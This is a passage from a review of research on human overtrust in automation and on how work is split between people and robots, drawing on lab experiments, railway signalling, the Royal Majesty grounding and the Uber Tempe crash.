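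In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023), operators worked with search-and-rescue robots whose autonomy either stayed constant or changed with a software estimate of the operator's trust. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) compared letting people choose their own part of an assembly job while a robot adapted to them with having the system tell both what to do. In *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues, 2023), factory employees either divided the tasks between themselves and a robot arm or accepted a ready-made division. The table also includes two experiments discussed earlier, one by Gombolay and colleagues and one from *Fitts' List Revisited*.

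| Study | Arrangements compared | What people preferred | Performance and workload | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* | Constant autonomy based on a trust rating; autonomy that changed with estimated trust | Changing autonomy (16 of 16) | More success and lower workload with changing autonomy | Probably the better results |
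| Merlo and colleagues | Free choice of tasks with a robot that adapts; tasks assigned by the system | Free choice (12 of 14); one preferred assignments, one had no preference | Free choice was faster; on the NASA-TLX, only frustration differed, and it was lower with free choice | Mostly control and speed; one person trusted the assignments |
| Schmidbauer and colleagues | Workers' own division of tasks; a ready-made one | Own division (18 of 25) | Nine failures in each; equal total workload, but more physical demand with own division | Knowledge of the work, wish to stay involved |
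| Gombolay and colleagues | Participant, robot, or both decide who does what | Robot decides (highest ratings) | Fastest when the robot decided; no workload scale | Less planning, better coordination |
| *Fitts' List Revisited* | Four constant ways to split position and force control | Person controls position, robot controls force (highest ratings) | Least physical effort when the robot did both | Possibly a feeling of control |

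### Schemes that change during the work

The search-and-rescue experiment compares constant and adaptive allocation most directly. Participants first tried one robot with an autonomy level of 0.9 and another with a level of 0.1, for as many trials as they liked, and then rated their trust in each on a ten-point scale. In the constant condition, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level based on this rating. In the adaptive condition, software kept estimating the operator's trust during the work and adjusted the robots' autonomy to match.

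All 16 participants preferred the adaptive condition, and they also did better in it. A robot that a participant trusted a great deal presumably got a high constant level of autonomy, which an overtrusting operator should like, yet nobody preferred the constant condition. Since everyone gave the same answer, differences in trust between participants cannot have affected their preferences in this experiment. But with only 16 participants, a unanimous result would not be very surprising even if about 17% of people would choose constant autonomy. The two conditions may also have felt less different to participants with high trust, because the software would have left their robots' autonomy high in the adaptive condition too.

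In Merlo and colleagues' experiment, a person and a robot arm sat on opposite sides of a table and assembled two figures, a human and a tree, from 14 coloured pieces. Some pieces had to go down before others. With free choice, people placed whichever available piece they liked and told the robot in ordinary speech what they wanted from it, such as to finish the figure on the left. A language model turned each request into numbers, and the robot gave every piece it could place a score:

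score = request factor × nearness to the person's hand

The robot scores each piece by multiplying a request factor by the piece's nearness to the person's hand, then takes the piece with the lowest score. The request factor is 0.01 for a piece the person wants the robot to place, 100 for a piece the person wants to place, and 1 for any other. Nearness is the closest piece's distance divided by the piece's own distance, so it is 1 for the closest piece and smaller for those farther away. With no requests, a piece 20 cm from the person's hand and another 60 cm away score 1 and 0.33, so the robot takes the far one. If the person asks the robot to place the near piece, its score drops to 0.01 and the robot takes it instead.

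In the other condition, the system ignored requests and used a screen to assign the person and the robot their next pieces. This was technically adaptive allocation, since the system worked out each assignment as the task went on, but the assignments hardly varied. The person and the robot always placed seven pieces each, and every participant got the same first two assignments, so participants may well have experienced it as a constant division of work.

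Of the 12 people who preferred free choice, five gave reasons to do with being in charge and three mentioned speed. The team did finish sooner with free choice, and people spent less time waiting. Part of the gain probably came from people doing more of the work, since they placed 8.7 pieces on average with free choice and seven with assignments. With assignments, everyone had to keep to the robot's pace. An operator who overtrusted the robot could have used free choice to leave most of the pieces to it, but on average people placed more themselves.

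The free-choice condition differed from the other in several ways. People could talk to the robot and choose their own pieces, and they found its next move easier to predict. An experimenter also recorded by hand which pieces the person had placed, because the camera system could not track so many objects quickly enough. The result therefore does not show which feature people liked, or whether they would like the system as much if it had to track their actions itself.

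### Who should decide a constant division

Gombolay and colleagues found that people preferred to let a robot decide who does what, whereas Schmidbauer and colleagues found that most workers preferred to decide for themselves. Both experiments varied who divided the tasks, but the division was set before work began and stayed the same until the end, so neither result shows whether people prefer constant or adaptive allocation.

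In Gombolay's first experiment, 24 participants recruited around a university campus each worked with a robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching and building, for a total of 16. The robot could only fetch. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. In the manual condition, the participant assigned all 16 jobs on paper. In the shared condition, participants picked their own jobs and the robot's scheduling program assigned the rest. In the autonomous condition, the program assigned everything.

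| Who assigned the jobs | Planning time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Both | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot's plan saved 347 seconds compared with the participant's, and 285 of those came from faster planning. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it made the assignments, and least willing if they had to make them all. One wrote that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". Although the researchers did not tell participants their times, participants agreed more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible when the robot made the plan.

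Overtrust doesn't explain the preference, because confidence in the robot's planning would have been justified. Trust ratings don't explain it either. After each trial, participants rated whether the robot was trustworthy and whether they and the robot trusted each other. Neither rating differed reliably between the three conditions, although nine others did, including satisfaction with the team's performance. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in trust.

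Schmidbauer and colleagues worked with 25 employees of an Austrian maker of electronic devices, 22 of them from production. The job had 18 steps, and either the worker or the robot arm could do 13 of them, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible divisions. In one condition, workers assigned these 13 steps before the run by dragging each one on a screen to their own lane or the robot's. In the other, the robot did all 13, leaving four steps for the worker.

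Most of the workers preferred to divide the tasks themselves, and they felt more competent and more in control when they did. They were also more satisfied with the task allocation, but no more satisfied with the work itself or its result, and they rated the collaboration better under the ready-made division. Their own divisions involved more physical work, and workers made five mistakes that needed someone to step in, compared with one under the ready-made division. The researchers set no goals for speed or quality, so it is hard to say how much the mistakes mattered. Still, any mismatch between preference and performance here comes from people preferring to make their own choices rather than accept a constant division.

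Schmidbauer and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Gombolay's because their participants were assembly workers with a real interest in how a factory arranges their jobs, which students can only imagine. That may be part of the explanation, but the planning was also much harder in Gombolay's experiment. His participants spent about five minutes on a puzzle with deadlines and shared stations, while the factory workers dragged boxes on a screen and had no target to meet. Handing over the planning therefore saves a lot of effort in the Lego task but hardly any in the factory task. Neither group of researchers varied the difficulty of planning, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. Schmidbauer and colleagues found that preference did not depend on whether their participants worked in assembly, but they had too few participants from outside production for this comparison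 to be informative.

The factory result fits poorly with the idea that people readily overtrust robots and so want a constant arrangement. The ready-made division gave the robot every task it could do, yet 18 of the 25 people preferred their own division. Four people recreated the ready-made division exactly when they were free to choose. Great confidence in the robot would explain this, but the researchers suggest that three of them may have wanted to see whether earlier failures would happen again, and that the fourth was curious about what the robot could do. The researchers did not measure trust, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

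Other workers kept particular steps for themselves, especially checking and comparing, even though the researchers had told them that the robot could do these steps and it had done them in the ready-made division. Workers most often said they had chosen according to who was more competent. Perhaps they underestimated the robot because an arm with a gripper looks suited to moving things but not to inspecting them. If so, they doubted its ability at only one kind of task.

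### Trust in the robot's work and trust in its plans

The one participant in Merlo and colleagues' experiment who preferred the system's assignments wrote: "The robot appeared to follow a strategy; I trusted it." The participant did not understand the reasons for the assignments, but believed that the robot was optimising the collaboration. The system followed a simple rule of giving the person the nearest piece that was ready to be placed, which saves some reaching but does not necessarily make the team fast.

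This participant probably also took longer with the assignments. Merlo and colleagues compared the 14 pairs of completion times with a signed-rank test, which ranks people by how much their two times differ, and report a p-value below 0.001. With 14 people, the p-value can be this low only if the ranks of those who were slower with free choice add up to 4 or less. So at most two people can have been slower with free choice, and their differences must have been among the smallest. The person who trusted the assignments was therefore very likely faster without them, or only a little slower. This is the clearest sign of overtrust affecting a preference in any of these experiments. But it rests on one sentence that the person wrote after the experiment, and the experimenters had not tried to change anyone's trust. This person also tried the assignments last, when practice might have made the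 work feel easier, though the six others who had the same order all preferred free choice.

The participant also trusted the robot's plan and preferred to let the system decide. Operators who are confident in the search robot's driving have a reason to refuse software that takes the driving away from it, whereas operators who are confident in that software have a reason to let it switch the allocation. The participant's comment is about allocation, so if anything, it suggests that trust could make adaptive allocation more attractive.

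People may not distinguish trust in a robot from trust in the software that assigns the work, since the software works through the robot's actions. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, which proposes a model of how people experience task allocation, leaves this question open. If people don't make the distinction, a single question about trust in the robot could get a high score both from someone who admires its driving and from someone who admires its judgment about when to hand over, although the two might want different allocation schemes.

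Gombolay's second experiment gives some evidence that the distinction matters. The researchers repeated the design with a person in the robot's role, working at the same pace. This co-leader pretended to draw up the schedule, which the same program actually produced. Participants agreed more strongly that they and the co-leader trusted each other when the co-leader was human. But they clearly preferred to let the robot decide who did what, and showed no reliable preference for letting the human decide.

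When participants in the shared condition chose their own jobs alongside a robot co-leader, they took on about 12% more work than the program would have given them. Alongside a human co-leader, they took on about 11% less. They therefore left less work to the robot than to an equally fast human, even though they preferred the robot as a planner. Someone who overtrusted the robot as a worker would have left more to it. The questions on mutual trust may partly have measured goodwill, which matters less in a scheduler than competence does. Even so, these results make it risky to use a general trust rating to predict who should allocate the work.

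### Control, effort and predictability

Operators' wish for control explains several findings better than overtrust does. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, 26 people rated four constant ways of dividing a task between themselves and a robot, on scales from −2 to 2. They rated usefulness at 1.04 when they controlled position and the robot controlled force, 0.66 when the robot controlled both, 0.18 when they controlled both, and −0.01 when the robot controlled position and they controlled force. Satisfaction ratings followed a similar pattern. The difference between the two highest-rated arrangements was not statistically reliable, so people did not clearly prefer sharing the work to leaving it all to the robot.

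Participants also rated how autonomous they felt. The median was 18.5 when they controlled position and the robot controlled force, 6.5 when these roles were reversed, and 4.5 when the robot controlled both. Controlling position therefore seems to have made people feel in charge. This may explain why preference diverged slightly from physical demand, with full robot control taking the least effort but not getting the best ratings. If so, people wanted to steer, which is the opposite of what overtrust predicts.

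The ratings also show why it matters which constant arrangement researchers offer. People rated one of the four constant arrangements as clearly useful (1.04) and another as not useful at all (−0.01). They would probably have appeared to prefer adaptive allocation if researchers had compared it only with the second of these, but might have appeared to prefer constant allocation if the comparison had been only with the first.

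*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) examined people's sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action, when they share control with an assistive robot. The 24 participants could tell how strongly the robot was steering towards the goal, and their sense of agency fell as the robot's autonomy rose. There was a trade-off between agency and task performance, so an operator who values agency may prefer the arrangement that performs worse. In the search task, that operator could refuse to let the robot always drive even while knowing that it drives better.

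People differ in how much they want control. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) presents a planner that allocates and schedules tasks partly according to a person's performance and whether they prefer to lead or follow. If this preference is fairly stable, some people will choose to follow the robot whatever its reliability, and their choices will look like high trust. To attribute a preference for constant allocation to overtrust, a researcher would also have to measure how much people want to lead.

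Some people prefer to leave more of the work to the robot because it saves them effort. Gombolay's participants are one example. Schmidbauer and colleagues also cite work by Munzur and others in which people preferred a semi-autonomous robot to one that needed an instruction for every action. These people may have wanted fewer interruptions, regardless of how capable they thought the robot was.

Predictability is often a reason to prefer a constant arrangement, as it was for the participant in the 2024 industrial experiment who liked a robot with a constant speed and path. But a flexible arrangement can be more predictable if the person controls it. In Merlo and colleagues' experiment, people found the robot's next action easier to predict with free choice. One participant used speech to give the robot its own part of the table, and preferred free choice because this made the robot predictable.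 When the system assigned the tasks, nearly 70% of participants said they couldn't understand the basis for the assignments or hadn't paid attention. (The reported percentages include 1% who thought the assignments were random, which is impossible with 14 people, since one person is 7%.) So people who want predictability prefer whichever arrangement they understand, which is not always constant allocation.

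### Preferences that change with experience

Most of these experiments were short, and the factory workers had never used such a robot before. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), which examines how people talk to and direct several robots, many participants wanted robots to start with limited autonomy and gain more as they adapted to the user's needs or habits. Several participants considered trust critical. One worried about delicate objects, and another about tasks that depend on personal taste. Several others wanted a robot to do familiar tasks alone but ask for help with unfamiliar or complex ones.

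These answers link trust to allocation more directly than most of the experiments do, but they concern how much the robot should do, and participants wanted that amount to change over time. A person who gives a robot more freedom each month might eventually leave it in charge permanently, which would be a constant allocation that grew out of trust. Whether this would be overtrust depends on how well the robot does its added tasks, which a stated preference doesn't reveal. Many participants also preferred to assign tasks themselves and thought this was quicker, the opposite of what Gombolay's participants experienced.

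Too little confidence can also lead to a poor division of work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compared teams of operators and robots with fully autonomous robots in 16 search-and-rescue missions in real environments. One operator reported taking over when they lacked confidence in the autonomy, which made robots roll over and damaged hardware. Another described the urge to "take over because you don't trust them". Over time, the operators moved from managing the robots closely to trusting their autonomy.

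The change probably made the operators more willing to leave the robots alone, but it doesn't show that they had become overconfident, because their earlier takeovers had caused damage and the autonomy had since improved. If researchers had asked at the start, the operators might have preferred to control everything by hand. Later they might have chosen permanent autonomy, or autonomy with the option to intervene. One operator who had learned to trust the robots said that they were probably less efficient alone than "when I can jump in", which is an argument for adaptable allocation.

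People's choices also don't always match what they say they want. Schmidbauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Klaer and Wibranek in which 12 people assigned transport and measurement tasks to themselves or a robot over four rounds. People who said they would rather give the robot tasks with many measurements gave it the task with the fewest. They may not have noticed the mismatch, or other features of the tasks may have mattered more to them once they had to choose. Interview answers are therefore weak evidence of how operators would allocate tasks in practice.

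Choices that operators make during a task can show the effect of confidence more directly. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the robot's reports of its own expected competence changed how much control people gave it. Of these studies, this one came closest to manipulating confidence. But participants could always switch between manual and automatic control, and the experimenters did not offer them constant allocation as an alternative.

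### How directly the evidence links confidence to constant allocation

There is little evidence linking overtrust to a preference for constant task allocation. In the search-and-rescue and Tangram-style assembly experiments, 30 people compared a more flexible scheme with a less flexible one. Of these, 28 preferred the more flexible scheme and one had no preference. The remaining person preferred the less flexible scheme and trusted the system's assignments, which were formally adaptive. Nobody in either experiment is known to have preferred constant allocation because they were confident in the robot's own work.

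These studies do not rule out a link between overtrust and a preference for constant allocation, because they gave overtrust little chance to appear. Gombolay and Merlo gave their robots simple jobs and did not build in failures for participants to overlook. In the factory study, the robot sometimes failed, but the researchers did not ask workers how reliable they thought it was. None of the experiments combined a robot that does worse at particular moments with a second task that keeps the operator from noticing.

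Most participants also could not choose between a robot that always does the whole job and a scheme that sometimes takes the work away from it, which is the choice that would interest an operator overconfident in the robot. The search-and-rescue experiment came closest to offering that choice. In the assembly experiments, the person always had a share of the work, and in Gombolay's the robot could not build at all.

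The samples are also small. One person in 14 (7%) preferred the assignments, but this result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from almost zero to about a third. If raising people's confidence in a robot increased the share who prefer constant allocation from 7% to 25%, researchers would need about 128 people, split into two equal groups, to detect the increase by the usual standards. The largest experiment in the table had 26 participants, and in every experiment each participant tried all the arrangements.

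Researchers would also need to ask separately about confidence in the robot's work and confidence in the software that reallocates tasks. If confidence in the robot's work raised the preference for constant allocation only among people who expected too much of the robot, that would directly support the overtrust explanation. If the preference rose just as much among people who judged the robot correctly, it would be more likely that they thought switching tasks wasn't worth the trouble when the robot worked well.

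## Evidence from workplaces and accidents

Unlike most participants in the experiments, railway signallers, ships' officers and test drivers usually work with the same machine for months or years, and their mistakes can kill people. There is less direct evidence about these workers, and much of it comes from accidents.

### Railway signallers and automated route setting

In parts of the British rail network, software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) reads the timetable, sets the route for each train and decides which late train goes first. It does not show its decisions in advance. The signaller can switch it off, exclude one stretch of track, or set a route before the software does. Signallers rarely switch ARS off altogether, but they often step in to force or prevent a single decision. They therefore work under adaptable allocation, changing the division of work one train at a time.

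Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in four signalling centres, all of whom had at least five years' experience of ARS. There were 24 sessions because three signallers happened to be on duty twice. A researcher coded the signaller's activity every five seconds from 4:30 to 6 p.m., for 1,080 codes per session. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

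| Activity | Average share of session | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time (chatting, reading, making tea) | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Signallers at the same workstation, with nearly the same trains, behaved very differently. To allow for differences between workstations, Balfe and colleagues ranked each signaller against others at the same workstation. They excluded two sessions with significant disruption and counted each person once, which left 19 people. They then compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most.

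Operators who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that it showed them what it was going to do, and that they trusted it. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ reliably in how competent they thought ARS was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding mattered more than reliability or competence, and that trust in real workplaces may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory.

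The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. Laboratory experiments give people machines of different reliability, but these signallers all used the same system, so the study could compare only their opinions of it. Everyone agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so that statement could not distinguish the two groups, although one of the reliability statements did. Seven of the 19 statements showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one, but these differences are probably not independent, because someone who likes ARS will tend to agree with several favourable statements. The direction of cause is also unclear, because signallers who understand ARS may see less need to step in, or those who leave it alone may learn more about how it behaves.

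Signallers who rarely intervene are not necessarily complacent, which would mean checking too little. A signaller who can predict that ARS will give the right train priority has no reason to set the route by hand. Another may step in once, early, and avoid having to make three corrections later. Signallers who sat back in their chairs often intervened soon afterwards, so they were evidently still monitoring the screen. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. The study did not measure delays or missed errors, which would have shown whether anyone was checking too little.

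Two of its results do suggest a risk. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. If that confidence is too high, they could miss a bad decision while chatting. But the answers of signallers who monitored most and least did not differ reliably, and a researcher sitting nearby may have made everyone more attentive. One signaller also intervened far more on one day than on another, although the workstation was the same and no problems were reported on either day.

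The signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral, and most thought it less competent than themselves. In a simple version of Lee and Moray's model, people with more confidence in themselves than in the machine should work by hand. Yet ARS was switched off in only one of the 24 sessions. The signallers may have kept it on because it saves work on routine trains, and because they could overrule it without giving up that help. All of them thought it performed badly during disruption, when they would be busiest.

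### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot did not detect the switch and no longer corrected for drift. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

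The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. A louder alarm would sound if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both used the same speed and heading readings, so their errors matched and the alarm did not sound.

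The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver that was feeding the autopilot. The plot therefore always agreed with the map on the radar display, even when the GPS position was wrong. Counting the officers' checks, as researchers do in the laboratory, might not have revealed this problem.

The ship also had Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio signals from land. If the drift was steady, the ship moved off course by about half a mile an hour. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile in the open sea, so the difference should have looked suspicious after a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. At a steady drift, the difference would have been about 14 miles by then. The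 NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

Other warnings came in the last few hours. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lane, and assumed it was that buoy without seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who did nothing. He did not see the next buoy either but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout later reported blue and white water ahead, he again took no action. The shallow-water alarm was set to zero metres, the setting for harbours. At the usual three metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

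The investigators named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. They wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". They also thought three and a half years of reliable service might have persuaded the officers that they did not need a second source. This fits the theory that good experience leads people to check less, but the investigators were inferring what the officers believed.

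The officers had stepped in before when they could see that the automation had gone wrong. GPS reception had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which set off the alarm and made the radar map jump about. The officers had learned to switch the autopilot to a mode that held a set course without using the GPS position, and to wait until reception returned. On this voyage, the only signs of a fault on the equipment itself were the brief chirps and the small letters in the chart room. Greater willingness to take over would have helped only if something had made the officers suspect one.

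### The Tempe crash and driver assistance

In March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the events by the number of seconds before impact.

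| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | System detects the pedestrian but does not classify her as one |
| 1.2 s | System recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its response |
| About 1 s | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | System sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 s | Operator begins to steer |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It also did not perform emergency braking when braking could only soften a collision, and left that to the operator. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this was inactive while Uber's system drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations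 of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly.

A camera facing the car's operator provides a much better record of monitoring than the testimony of the ship's officers. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes or so, she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Records from her phone showed that it was streaming a television show. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to a tablet in the car, which showed the route and let her log events. The tablet had recorded no input from her for the last 19 minutes.

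The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But the video shows only where she looked, not whether she looked away because she trusted the car, was bored, or wanted to see the programme. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which may have encouraged trust.

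The investigators also criticised Uber. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars, which left one person with more to do and nobody to notice if that person stopped watching. It could review videos of its operators but rarely did. Uber had never reprimanded this operator and had given her a performance reward a few months earlier. If she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, a supervisor who watched a few of the recordings might have noticed before anyone was hurt.

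Ordinary drivers get less training than test operators, and usually nobody reviews how they watch the road. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. The agency linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes and found a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which matches the definition of overtrust. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, but after further crashes the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Because the investigation, like the one in Tempe, started from crashes, it cannot show what share of drivers expect too much of Autopilot.

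### Whether complacency explains an accident

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like a scientific explanation. In their view, it replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into things that researchers can measure. They also argued that it is hard to disprove and that people apply it to situations the original research did not cover.

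The objection is especially strong when investigators work backwards from an accident. Once they know that Loran-C would have shown the error, officers who didn't check it look complacent. If the cable had held, the same conduct would have looked normal. Calling the officers complacent adds little if the only evidence is that they failed to check. *On Your Watch* retells the grounding with a different emphasis, tracing the part that automation plays in the success and failure of navigation and looking for ways to make automated systems better team players.

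Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three concepts in their title and pointed to a large body of experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. In principle, this answers the charge of circularity, because a measurement of someone's trust taken before a failure can fail to predict whether the person catches it, as the weak results for trust questionnaires show.

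The reply works for complacency only where researchers can say how much checking was enough and can measure the checking separately from the error. The Berlin experiments, which logged every piece of data that participants opened, come close to this, although Moray and Inagaki's question about the right amount of checking still applies. Of the two accidents, Tempe meets the condition better. Someone whose job is to watch the road and who looks away for a third of a drive is checking too little, whether or not anyone steps in front of the car. No recording shows where the Royal Majesty's officers looked, but the hourly plots show that they relied on one source. Longstanding practice was to use at least two, so the investigators had a standard that did not depend on the grounding. In both cases the evidence supports a finding of inadequate checking, but it is much weaker evidence of the state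 of mind behind it.

### What accident reports leave out

The Tempe video shows the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. That look was more than five times as long as the one that preceded the collision, but nothing happened, and nobody would have investigated it if the drive had ended safely.

Accident reports seldom record such harmless lapses, which makes it hard to know how dangerous a habit is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators are distracted on 3,000 of 10,000 trips, that a hazard requiring them to act occurs once in every 1,000 trips, and that distracted operators always crash when they meet a hazard while attentive ones never do. About three of the distracted trips will end in a crash, and the other 2,997 or so will end safely. Investigators will find distraction in every crash, but they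 would also do so if operators were distracted on all 10,000 trips, so they cannot tell from crashes alone how common distraction is.

Incident reports from aviation have the same limitation. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of a NASA database by Mosier and others, which found that 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Some overlap is inevitable, because a missed signal is one of the main reasons for suspecting over-reliance. The figure also leaves out flights on which pilots relied on the automation just as much and had nothing to report.

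Records of ordinary work would help investigators estimate the risk better. Uber's cameras could have shown how long operators looked away on trips without incident, and researchers can observe experts at work, as they did in the study of signallers. Neither method would be enough alone, because a camera can show that someone looked at the road but not what they noticed, and a 90-minute session will seldom include a serious failure.

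Accident reports also give little evidence of which allocation operators would have chosen. Uber decided that the software would drive and that one person would supervise it. The cruise line chose the bridge system, and its officers followed the ship's routine of leaving the autopilot on the programmed track. The operator in Tempe could have taken control at any time, but she was looking elsewhere when she needed to, so her failure to do so doesn't show that she preferred constant allocation. Neither report records anyone asking the operators whether they would have preferred regular spells of manual control, or software that handed back the steering when it was unsure. The signallers' behaviour is the closest evidence of a preference, since they could have switched ARS off or left it alone. Most of them kept it on and stepped in, though this may also reflect the rules and habits of their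 signalling centres.

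## Experiments that try to correct overtrust and its effect on allocation

The officers of the Royal Majesty and the operator in Tempe had both seen their machines work well for a long time. Employers can try to counter the effect of such experience by making the automation fail during training. Designers can have the robot report its expected performance or explain changes in task allocation, or they can give software the authority to act when the operator does not. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but they mostly measured monitoring, trust and performance, and seldom asked which allocation people preferred.

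### Making the automation fail in training

Bahner and colleagues used the simulated spacecraft that the Berlin group uses to count people's checks. They warned all 24 engineering students that the automated aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure that they knew. In the 100-minute test, the aid then handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

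Students who had experienced failures in training looked up more data while no alarm was showing (19.1 items a minute, against 14.4 for students who had only been warned). When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18% of the trained students failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the warned students. The groups were small. The 18% is 2 people out of 11, and 80% is not a possible share of the 11 or 12 people in the warned group, so the researchers must have left some of them out. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 18% of the trained students and 22% of the warned students failed to notice in time. Experiencing one real failure had apparently done for the warned students what training had done for the others. The training helped students catch the first failure, which at work may be the one that hurts somebody.

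The effect was also narrow. On the next fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups, although most of them had just caught the aid missing a fault. About four in five of those who acted on it had not opened all the data they needed. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper instead gave trainees wrong diagnoses. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked at the data no more often when there was no alarm. Someone who learns in training that a search robot gets stuck may therefore still believe its report that a room is empty. Trainers would have to stage a failure of each function that matters, which takes time and requires them to know in advance how the machine can fail.

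Despite the warning, students in both groups checked only about 60% of the data relevant to a diagnosis. This fits the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments suggest that well-targeted failures can at least get people to check more.

It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The cruise control could not brake hard enough in an emergency, so an alert told the driver to brake. Before the alerts were available, students took 1.62 seconds on average to start braking. After a run of correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a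 second longer than before the alerts were available. The alert failed again on the next trial for ten of them, and they braked after 1.73 seconds, so they were evidently watching the road again.

The students' ratings of the alerts recovered quickly, and Inagaki and colleagues infer that drivers may soon rely on them again. The experiment could not confirm this because every later alert was correct. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, people kept checking the aid after their trust in it had recovered.

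None of these researchers asked trainees how they would like to divide the work. Seeing the robot fail on hard stretches should raise an operator's estimate of its failure rate and make adaptive allocation more attractive. But an operator who has watched a robot fail ten times in an hour may ask to do all the driving, which is also constant allocation.

### Robots that report their own competence

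A robot could instead indicate before each job how well it is likely to do. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* tested this on 155 people recruited online, using the grid task with a switch between manual and automatic driving. Before some tasks, the screen described the robot's confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software chose the label by simulating the route 100 times and comparing the runs that scored above zero with those that scored below it. A run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a crater and 1 for every move. Some participants got random labels instead.

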